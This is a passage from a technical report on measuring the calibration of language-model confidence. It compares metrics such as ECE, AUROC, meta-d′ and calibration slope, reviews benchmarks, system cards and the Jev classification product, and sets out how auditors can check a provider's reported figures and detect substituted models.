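| ECE, distribution-aligned | 0.30 | 0 |

Neither model has any calibration error, yet instance alignment strongly favours the stronger one and distribution alignment strongly favours the weaker one.

Selecting or weighting answers by their outcome causes the problem because it changes the share of right answers at each level of confidence. Grouping answers by confidence is harmless, since calibration is defined at each level. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), which concerns forecasts of extreme events, cites a proof that a proper scoring rule stops being proper when an evaluator multiplies it by a weight that depends on the outcome. The distribution-aligned Brier score uses such weights. With the weights above, a model whose answers have a 90% chance of being right would get its best expected score by reporting 0.6.

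*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* justifies the weights by analogy with medical studies. If treated patients are older than untreated ones, researchers can reweight the patients until the ages match. The model corresponds to the treatment, the correctness of its answers to age, and the calibration loss to the medical outcome. But age comes before treatment and can influence who receives it, whereas correctness is a result of which model answered. Reweighting by correctness therefore removes part of the difference between the models rather than an outside influence on it.

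The paper also states an assumption it calls "conditional exchangeability". Under this assumption, a change in the model's accuracy would not change the distribution of its confidences on right answers or the distribution on wrong answers. The assumption holds for a model that always reports 0.95, but generally fails for one that lowers its confidence on harder questions, as a calibrated model must.

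The scores are still useful as answers to different questions:

- Ordinary ECE measures how far a user would be misled by taking each model's stated confidence literally on these questions.
- Instance alignment compares the two models' confidence on shared successes and shared failures. The failures are the more revealing part. Verbalised confidence and P(True) were often close to 1 even on questions that both models got wrong, while self-consistency was less extreme.
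- Distribution alignment estimates what the error would be if accuracy fell and confidence did not respond.
- Candidate alignment compares the models as judges of the same answers. It is the only one of the three adjustments that makes them forecast the same events, but it does not measure how a model's confidence in its own answers works in normal use.

Distribution alignment, which the paper recommends as the default, is hard to defend as the default for an audit because it can assign a large error to a perfectly calibrated model. A simpler supplement to ECE is to report accuracy together with the average confidence on right answers and on wrong answers. For two models that always report 0.95, both averages would be 0.95, and a reader could see that only their accuracy differs.

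### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the *hard-easy effect*. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, after registering their study plan in advance.

Their main test, *LifeEval*, gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare each confidence with a known probability instead of a single right-or-wrong outcome. (They report that they had originally planned to score outcomes as right or wrong.) The permitted margin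 sets the difficulty before any model answers. This matters because classifying questions as hard when models happen to get them wrong can produce a hard-easy effect by chance alone.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the wider margin, but by less than the actual probability did.

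The usual explanation is regression to the mean. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it varies less than accuracy does. Suppose a model's confidence changes half as much as its accuracy and the two agree at 70%. The model is then underconfident on a benchmark where it is right 90% of the time, because its confidence is 80%, and overconfident on one where it is right half the time, because its confidence is 60%. Michael and colleagues found such a split on their other tests, where most models were underconfident on school science questions and overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam.

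LifeEval also largely avoids the accuracy confound. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%. Their calibration still differed widely. The last column in this selection is the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is 0 if confidence fully tracks difficulty and about 1 if confidence does not vary with it.

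| Model | Score | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

Differences in accuracy cannot explain the range in ECE here, from 0.025 to 0.267. The slopes show that ACE's assumption about confidence fits some models but not others. Claude Haiku 3 gave about the same confidence on easy and hard questions, so reweighting its answers would estimate its error on harder questions fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 lowered its confidence on harder questions almost as much as it should have, so reweighting would overestimate its error.

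In LifeEval, the five models sold as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six others. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, by contrast, the advantage of reasoning often shrank or disappeared after adjustment for accuracy. The LifeEval results suggest that at least some of the advantage is not due to accuracy, but the two groups also differ in size, developer and release date. The ACE pairs avoid these differences by comparing each model with itself. LifeEval's questions also all have the same form, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

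### Matching accuracy or matching difficulty

AUROC avoids one part of the accuracy confound because it does not depend on the share of correct answers, but it still varies with the questions in the test.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. A model gives the easy ones a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90% of them right, and gives the hard ones a confidence of 0.3 and gets 30% right. Its AUROC is 0.81. On the hard questions alone, its AUROC is 0.5 because every confidence is the same. The model can rank its answers only by telling easy questions from hard ones.

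Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons between languages. On the translated exam questions that Grimbly gave to seven models, the average AUROC of token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the 16 African languages. Accuracy in the African languages was about half that in English. The lower AUROC could mean that the models' confidence is a less reliable signal of correctness in those languages, or just that the questions are harder for the models there.

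Grimbly randomly discarded correct English answers until accuracy in English had fallen to the level for African languages. The gap in AUROC did not change, as expected, so lower accuracy in African languages is not the cause of the gap.

Grimbly got a very different result by giving harder English questions more weight until the accuracies matched, which left a gap of only 0.001. It measured each question's difficulty by the error rate of 5,226 other models on the original English version. The gap nearly vanished because confidence in English is also bad at ranking answers to hard questions. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the AUROC was 0.54, lower than the AUROC for the African languages on the whole test. When the difficulty score was based instead on the errors of the other models in the study, the gap was 0.048.

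The choice of English questions changed whether the models looked better calibrated in English or in the African languages. On all questions, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English. When compared with only the hardest English questions, ECE in the African languages was 0.09 lower, because the models gave many confident wrong answers to those English questions.

To compare the languages at equal English difficulty, Grimbly then divided the questions into ten groups by difficulty, computed the AUROC in each group for English and for the African languages, and averaged over the groups. This left a gap of 0.116 to 0.196, or 54% to 91% of the original, depending on the difficulty score and the weighting.

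It is unclear from these data whether AUROC is lower in the African languages because confidence is weaker there or because the questions are harder. A question that is easy for a model in English may be hard for it in Wolof. In the four easiest groups, accuracy was 46 to 56 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English. The AUROC gap was also largest where the accuracy gap was largest, with a correlation of 0.86. Where the accuracies were close, both were near chance, and confidence ranked answers badly in both English and the African languages.

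When Grimbly machine-translated the African-language questions into English, the gap at equal English difficulty fell from 0.18 to 0.14 for the eight models tested. Reading the question in an African language therefore accounts for some of the gap, though translation errors may account for part of what remains.

Operators may care less about the cause than the result. If the models had ranked the same answers perfectly, they could have answered 50.8% of the African-language questions without exceeding their English error rate, instead of 7.6%. Low accuracy and poor ranking therefore each account for about half of the shortfall. Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw and difficulty-adjusted gaps, and naming the English questions and the difficulty score used. The same advice applies when comparing two models in one language.

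### Separating knowledge from self-monitoring

Psychologists face a similar problem when they study *metacognition*, people's ability to judge their own thinking. Someone who is better at a task usually gets a better AUROC for confidence too, as *The future of metacognition research* notes. Many researchers separate metacognition from task ability using *signal detection theory*, which models a choice between two alternatives as a judgement about a noisy internal signal.

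Suppose a model has to say whether a film review is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each review produces a signal of some strength, and that positive reviews produce stronger signals on average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"):

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The sensitivity index d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1), or 2.

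*Meta-d′* is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. The *M-ratio* is meta-d′ divided by d′. If meta-d′ is 1.4 and d′ is 2, the M-ratio is 0.7, which means that the confidence ratings reflect only part of the information behind the choices. A ratio of 1 means that they reflect all of it. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, add that a ratio above 1 means the confidence ratings reflect information that the choices did not.

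*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence ratings lost some information.

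Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. GPT-5's AUROC differed between tasks but its M-ratio did not differ significantly, which suggests that the tasks changed how well it answered, not how well its confidence separated correct from incorrect answers at a given level of performance. In one comparison, Mistral on the speech-or-writing task had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on the sentiment task.

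The M-ratio does not completely remove the effect of task performance. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that a weaker dependence remains in studies of people, and that repeated tests of the same person often give quite different ratios with the usual number of trials. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, nevertheless found no measure that clearly outperformed the M-ratio.

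The greater difficulty in computing d′ for language models comes from open-ended questions. A model asked "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" can name anyone, so its answers can't be sorted into hits and false alarms. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers can relabel the answers as "correct" and "incorrect" and treat those as the two alternatives, though this may break the method's assumptions.

Cacioli argues that the relabelled ratio has no useful meaning. After relabelling, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. The remaining variation in Cacioli's data closely followed the spread of confidence on wrong answers relative to its spread on right ones (rank correlation 0.95). A model could therefore get a higher M-ratio without being better at recognising its mistakes.

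Cacioli's replacement, adapted from work by Peter Dayan, is *normalised metacognitive information*:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the confidence, and I is how much the confidence reduces it. The ratio I/H is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it reveals exactly which answers are right. It doesn't require a two-alternative task or assume normal distributions. To compute it, Cacioli sorted the confidences into eight groups. Small samples make the ratio too high, so Cacioli shuffled the confidences 2,000 times to estimate what chance alone would give, and subtracted that.

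With Cacioli's corrected marks, the new measure's values on TriviaQA ranged from 0.151 for Gemma 2 to 0.300 for the base version of Llama 3. AUROC ranked the four models in the same order, and the two measures' rankings also matched on the second question set.

Unlike AUROC, it gives a positive score to a model that is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, because information does not depend on direction. The Llama agent whose forecasts on household tasks had an AUROC of 0.293 would look informative, even though an operator who trusted its high forecasts would do worse than chance.

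The measure also does not control for difficulty. In the example with easy and hard questions, the model is right 60% of the time, so the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.97 bits. Knowing the model's confidence reduces this to 0.68 bits, which gives a ratio of 0.30. On the hard questions alone, the ratio is zero. A difference in scores between two models may therefore reflect a difference in self-monitoring, or only a difference in how widely the questions vary in difficulty for each model.

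## What developers, leaderboards and clinical studies report

Developers describe how they tested a new model in a *system card*, a long document published with the model. A calibration figure in a card is useful only if the developers also name the confidence signal, the metric and the questions. The word "calibration" in a card may have nothing to do with probabilities.

### Calibration in system cards

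In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model has better "timing and calibration of its engagement with potentially harmful requests". For example, the model raises concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation. This use of "calibration" doesn't involve a stated probability that can be compared with an outcome.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to the statistical meaning. According to the web summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the card treats calibration as part of honesty, meaning that the model expresses appropriate uncertainty and doesn't guess when its confidence is low. The tests in the summary cover hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and resistance to false premises and pressure.

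A hallucination rate measures how often a model is wrong, not how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 answers wrong. One gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, while the other gives 0.9 to its right answers and 0.3 to its wrong ones. Their hallucination rates are equal, but their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.026, and only the second model's users could filter out the errors with a confidence threshold. A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining more questions, which reduces its coverage but may not change its calibration.

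Scores also depend on the settings used in the evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Reporting the best result from several settings slightly inflates a model's score even if all the settings are equally good, because one will score highest by chance. It also creates a problem for calibration, because the confidences and the outcomes have to come from the same setting. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the GPT-6 Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

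Cards also change after release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the alignment section six days later to clarify which tests it had built after training. It also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone citing a figure from a card should therefore give the version's date, and should also name the exact model configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks, so the two could answer different parts of the same test and get different calibration scores.

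Readers cannot tell from public documents what a developer measured but did not report. A developer that tries five confidence signals and publishes only the best one looks the same as a developer that tried only one.

### ConfidenceBench

Public benchmarks apply the same procedure to every model. For ConfidenceBench, released in July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 questions, three times each, and had them give a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. The questions are split equally among spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A human volunteer answered each question once, with internet access and one minute per question.

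The table gives a selection. The last column, calculated here from the accuracies, shows the Brier score each system would have received if its confidence in every answer had equaled its overall accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
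| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score. Gemini's confidences improve on a constant confidence by 28% and Claude's by 43%, so more of Gemini's score comes from being right more often. The volunteer's confidences improve on the constant by half, the most in the table. Flash-Lite would have scored better by giving 55% confidence every time.

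ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for random guessing at 25% confidence. That baseline is harsh on a model that knows something. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 69% of the questions right, and even a perfectly calibrated constant confidence would have given it 0.212.

The published error margins, 0.006 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.012 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, cover only repeated runs on the same questions. Scores would also vary with a different set of 200 questions, with a standard error of up to 0.02 for a Brier score near 0.10. This makes the order of the top four models uncertain, but Flash-Lite is clearly last. The top models' ECE figures are also about as large as a perfectly calibrated model could get by chance on a test of this size.

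The paper concludes that more reasoning effort and larger models are both associated with better calibration. The evidence for effort is weak. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high (lower is better), and the low-effort score varied by 0.016 between runs. The smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133) both beat the full GPT-5 at low effort.

On the unknowable questions, models usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that, which the paper calls underconfidence. The questions are private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking why the models beat chance.

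All 15 models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the table provides no evidence about those two. Newer models may not do better, since Flash-Lite was one of the most recent Google models in the test.

### Other public tests

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on future events. The events happened after the models' training data ended, and answers were scored against the actual outcomes, so the test needed neither private questions nor model graders. All five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were overconfident. In ConfidenceBench, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. The difference between Claude versions may explain part of this contrast, as may the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues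 measured. A forecasting test goes out of date because later models can learn the outcomes in training.

Some tests allow a model to abstain and deduct marks for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.75 for k = 3. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another answers 60 and gets 55 right. The first scores higher without a penalty (70 to 55), but the second scores higher with k = 1 (50 to 40). The score depends on behaviour at one threshold, so it cannot replace a calibration metric for users who weigh errors differently. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions on which extra training in reasoning could make models worse at abstaining.

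A leaderboard's column heading may also be misleading. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), which covers 20 models and six benchmarks, uses "calibration" to mean discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Jev, a product sold on its probabilities

TypeSafe AI, a start-up, released Jev in mid-September 2026. A program sends Jev some data and a question with a list of options, and Jev returns a probability for each option instead of generating text. The program can then act on a likely answer and send a doubtful one to a person, so the product's usefulness depends on how accurate its probabilities are.

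In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), described a new training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions and wrote that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true in the narrow sense that Jev cannot return anything outside the list of options, but it can still give a wrong option a high probability. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the training aims for answers given a probability of 80% to be right about 80% of the time.

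TypeSafe has published little to support this. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of replications in political science, notes that the company documents prices, speed and nine known weaknesses, but no calibration metrics or results on public benchmarks. The launch post instead uses the predictions of the largest outside models as reference probabilities. Matching those models does not show that a product is calibrated, because the models may be miscalibrated themselves. If they assign a probability of 0.9 to each of a set of answers and only 70% are right, a product that matches them exactly is also overconfident by 0.2.

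The number that Jev labels "confidence" is also not its probability of being right. As Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, explain, Jev takes the highest probability $p_{\max}$ among the k options and rescales it so that an even spread gives zero:

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{k\,p_{\max}-1}{k-1}$$

With two options and a top probability of 0.9, Jev's confidence is 0.8. A customer who reads that as the probability of being right would conclude that Jev is underconfident by 0.1, even if it is perfectly calibrated. With 77 options, the rescaling hardly changes the top probability. It can also change how answers to different questions rank. A top probability of 0.6 between two options becomes a confidence of 0.2, while 0.5 among five options becomes 0.375. An auditor should therefore use the option probabilities rather than the confidence.

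### Outside tests of Jev

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), a company blog post, reports an outside test in which Jev sorted messages from Banking77, a public collection, into 77 categories. Jev was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1% and an ECE of 0.086. It was right on 97.5% of answers with a confidence of 1.0 and 44% of those between 0.6 and 0.7.

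Islam concludes that confidence scores at the top of the scale were reliable. They were accurate enough for many uses, but not exact. Jev rounds to two decimals, so a score of 1.00 means at least 0.995. About 505 answers had that score, so no more than about three should have been wrong, but about 13 were.

This is a case report covering one company, one task and one run. A much larger study by Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, included 3,076 Banking77 messages and got almost the same result, an accuracy of 79.7% and an ECE of 0.087. Because both results come from Banking77, their agreement supports Islam's measurements but is not evidence about other tasks.

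Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 datasets for less than $10. Here are six of them:

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 98.8% | 0.005 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 91.8% | 0.025 |
| CLINC150 | Sorting requests into 151 categories | 89.5% | 0.025 |
| Banking77 | Sorting messages into 77 categories | 79.7% | 0.087 |
| AfriXNLI | Logical relations between sentences, 18 languages | 64.0% | 0.165 |
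| Emotion | Naming the emotion in a short text | 58.5% | 0.279 |

Calibration was worst where accuracy was lowest, as expected from the accuracy confound. The Emotion labels come from hashtags, so some of the answers counted as Jev's errors may be correct. On MMLU, Jev scored higher on questions that need calculation (94.3%) than on the rest (91.3%), although it produces no working and TypeSafe lists arithmetic among its weaknesses. Two open models scored lower on the calculation questions than on the rest. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev's training data included MMLU questions, though they could not confirm this. A model is likely to be both right and confident about memorised answers, so its calibration on them is a poor guide to its calibration on new questions.

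The size of Jev's calibration advantage over an ordinary language model depends on how the results are averaged. Deußer and colleagues read option probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on the same requests. With all 279,925 multiple-choice answers pooled, Jev's ECE was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.063. Three large datasets supply 63% of those answers. If each of the 22 datasets counts equally, the average ECE is 0.061 for Jev and 0.068 for Qwen.

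Jev also has a yes/no mode, where its errors depended on how many questions a request contained. For single questions, the average probability of "yes" was 0.465, while the true share was 0.518. When a request contained many labels, such as 28 emotions, the average was 0.209 and the true share was 0.041. Jev answers each question separately, so it cannot take into account that only one or two emotions usually apply. Its ranking was still good, so a better threshold corrected much of the error. On unfair contract terms, thresholds chosen on 1,000 other examples raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75.

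Other tests found both overconfidence and underconfidence. Islam quotes a stress test from a public GitHub page in which Jev predicted 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19% of the time. Islam also quotes Rafe and Das's audit of police reports on road crashes, in which Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough. Describing Jev as "calibrated" or "overconfident" therefore means little without naming the task.

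Recalibration helps, but only to a point. In Islam's test, temperature scaling with 50 labelled messages cut the typical ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and 400 labels lowered it only to 0.058. But in 6.2% of messages, Jev had given the correct category a probability of exactly zero, so neither setting a threshold nor checking Jev's second choice could recover them. Brom and Weigang found the same rounding in requests to voice assistants, where about three quarters of Jev's answers gave one option a probability of 1.00. Temperature scaling cannot change such an answer unless the analyst first replaces the zeros with small positive numbers.

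Many customers want a guarantee that at least 95% of the answers the system accepts without human review are right, rather than a low ECE. Brom and Weigang tested two ways of providing such guarantees for Jev and an open competitor, Laya. The obvious method takes the lowest threshold at which accuracy in a labelled sample reaches the target. It missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations, because the search stops where the sample only just reaches the target, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below it as above it. A stricter method, *Learn then Test*, starts at the highest threshold and lowers it only while a statistical test rules out an accuracy below the target. It met the target in all 190 evaluations.

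Those evaluations drew the labelled sample and the later questions from the same source. On newly collected questions, the stricter method also failed in two of six cases. Changing the language made a bigger difference. A threshold set for Jev in English met its 95% guarantee in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

These results are for Jev 1.13. *OmniDecisionBench* (November 2026) reports an average ECE of 0.045 for the newer Jev 1.14 on tasks that include images. Because the tasks are different, this figure does not show whether Jev 1.14 is better calibrated than Jev 1.13.

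### What the first studies of Jev left out

In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 papers posted between September 19 and 24, in the first days of Jev testing. Most were about Jev, and the rest were mainly about similar open models. Of the 27 that evaluated a model, 12 gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. Calibration was relevant to papers that used the models' probabilities or described them as calibrated. Of the 17 such papers whose reporting was clear, 13 measured calibration and four did not.

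In at least seven papers, researchers made choices about the design, metric or threshold after seeing results. In a study of video quality, successive changes to the input raised the main correlation from 0.576 to 0.797. Results obtained this way tend to be better than a fresh test would produce.

Tang and Zheng also describe a study in which Jev looked for alignment failures in AI systems. Its ECE was 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168, and a provider could truthfully report either number. On each benchmark, Jev's average probability differed from the actual failure rate, and pooling let some of those errors cancel.

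The survey covers only posted papers, so it misses customers who tried Jev and wrote nothing, whether they found it badly calibrated or excellent. Striking failures such as the die test may also attract more attention than ordinary successes. It is therefore hard to tell in which direction the published record is biased.

### Intercept and slope in clinical prediction

Some early tests of Jev were medical. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared it with GPT-6 Sol on several benchmarks, including one with only 34 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study did not report ECE or AUROC for those cases because such estimates are unstable in small samples. This was sensible, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.17 with 34 answers, ten bins and confidences near 0.8.

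The study did give a Brier score for the 34 cases, but it added up the squared errors for every option, while ConfidenceBench counts only the error for the chosen one. For a random guess among four options, with a probability of 0.25 on each, the first version gives 0.75 and the second 0.1875. Readers comparing published Brier scores therefore need to check which version each paper used.

Clinical prediction models usually output a risk, such as a 5% chance that a patient has a disease, instead of a confidence in an answer. Medical statisticians often summarise their calibration with two numbers that are rare in work on language models. They fit a line between predicted and actual risk on the logit scale, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)):

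$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{event})=a+b\,\text{logit}(p)$$

The *calibration slope* is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of a model that has fitted the quirks of its training data. With a slope of 0.5 and a = 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too cautious.

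To estimate the *calibration intercept*, statisticians usually set b to 1 and fit only a. The ideal value is 0. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high on average, and a positive one means they are too low.

The crash audit shows why a report needs both the slope and the intercept. Jev's slope was 1.63, so its probabilities were not extreme enough. They were also too high overall. According to Tang and Zheng, the probabilities implied that 4.8% of the labels applied, while human readers found that 2.7% did. If every prediction had been the same, that difference would correspond to an intercept of about −0.6. Recalibration on labelled records cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

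Unlike ECE, the intercept and slope show the direction of the error. They also need no bins or absolute values, so chance does not inflate them in the same way. However, a straight line can miss curved patterns of error. For example, four equally large groups of patients might have predicted risks of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% and actual risks of 15%, 25%, 65% and 95%. The intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, both ideal, but the ECE is 0.05, and a reliability diagram would show that every group is off by 5 percentage points.

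The US Food and Drug Administration's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes Calzone, a software package that measures how closely a medical AI model's predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Its developers tested it on simulated data with both calibrated and deliberately miscalibrated predictions. The listing is evidence that the calculations work, but it doesn't show whether device makers publish the results.

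For rare diseases, ECE can make a serious error look small. Suppose a model gives every patient a 5% risk and 10% of them have the disease. The ECE is only 0.05, which would be respectable on an exam benchmark, but the predicted risk is half the actual rate. The calibration intercept is 0.75, well above the ideal value of 0. If doctors use the model to treat only patients whose risk is above 7.5%, they will treat nobody, even though the average risk is 10%.

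## Checking a reported figure without trusting the reporter

Outsiders could measure Jev's calibration themselves because anyone can send it questions and read its probabilities. Someone checking a provider's own published figure often has less to work with. An auditor has to establish four things:

1. The figure came from the model that users get.
2. The confidences are the model's own, and the provider did not adjust or replace them for the test.
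3. The questions were fresh, so neither the model nor the provider had seen them before.
4. The arithmetic is right.

### What each level of access can establish

An auditor who has only the published figure can check whether it agrees with other figures in the same report. If they all describe the same answers, and the Brier score counts only the chosen option, then

$$|\text{average confidence}-\text{accuracy}|\;\le\;\text{ECE}\;\le\;\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}$$

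A provider that reports an accuracy of 0.70, an average confidence of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.05 has made a mistake, because the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which here is 0.15. Figures that pass this check could still be invented. If the provider also publishes the confidence and mark for every answer, anyone can recompute the metrics, but this data does not prove where the confidences came from.

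An auditor who can use the service can write new questions, grade the answers and calculate the metric. Measuring verbalised confidence or self-consistency requires only the model's text output. The remaining risk is that the provider treats the audit differently from ordinary use. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. Keeping a question set private gives limited protection, because the provider receives the questions the first time an auditor sends them. Questions about future events are safer because nobody knows the answers when the auditor records the model's confidences. The auditor can grade them once the outcomes are known.

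If the service returns token probabilities and the model's weights are public, the auditor can also run the model and compare its probabilities with the service's. When Cai and colleagues surveyed 11 services in March 2025, seven returned some token probabilities, for at most 20 tokens at each position. The other four, including Anthropic and Mistral, returned none.

An auditor who has the full model can compute everything independently, but still has to show that users get the same model. Providers of proprietary models have commercial reasons to keep the weights secret, though a regulator may have legal powers to inspect them.

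| Access | Same model as users get | Model's own confidences | Fresh questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | No | No | No | Consistency only |
| Answers from the service | Partly, if the weights are public | Only as the service returns them | Yes, if newly written | Yes |
| Token probabilities | More reliably, if the weights are public | Approximately, if the weights are public | Yes, if newly written | Yes |
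| Full model | Only with a further check | Yes | Yes, if newly written | Yes |

### Which model a service runs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the official services are unavailable. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three of them on eight models each. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed a test that compares replies with those typical of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official model. A calibration figure measured through a reseller may therefore describe a different model from the one reported.

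A drop in accuracy shows that a reseller does not reproduce the official service, but it does not show why. A match with another model's typical replies is stronger evidence of substitution, though Zhang and colleagues stress that it proves neither substitution nor intent. A reseller can also pass the test and then switch models for later requests.

A compressed version of the right model is harder to detect than a different model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit version, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy. Benchmark scores hardly helped either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% in an 8-bit version.

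A newer test also needs only text from the service, but the auditor must have the claimed model's weights. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the claimed model on each reply and measure how unusual the reply is for that model:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

$s_t$ is the surprise of token t, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance the surprise would have if the claimed model had picked the token. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift the scores of all their replies together. The test therefore finds the one temperature that brings the average z closest to zero, then counts the replies with z above 3. It raises an alarm if this count is higher than the claimed model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.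 The limit was between five and eight replies out of 200.

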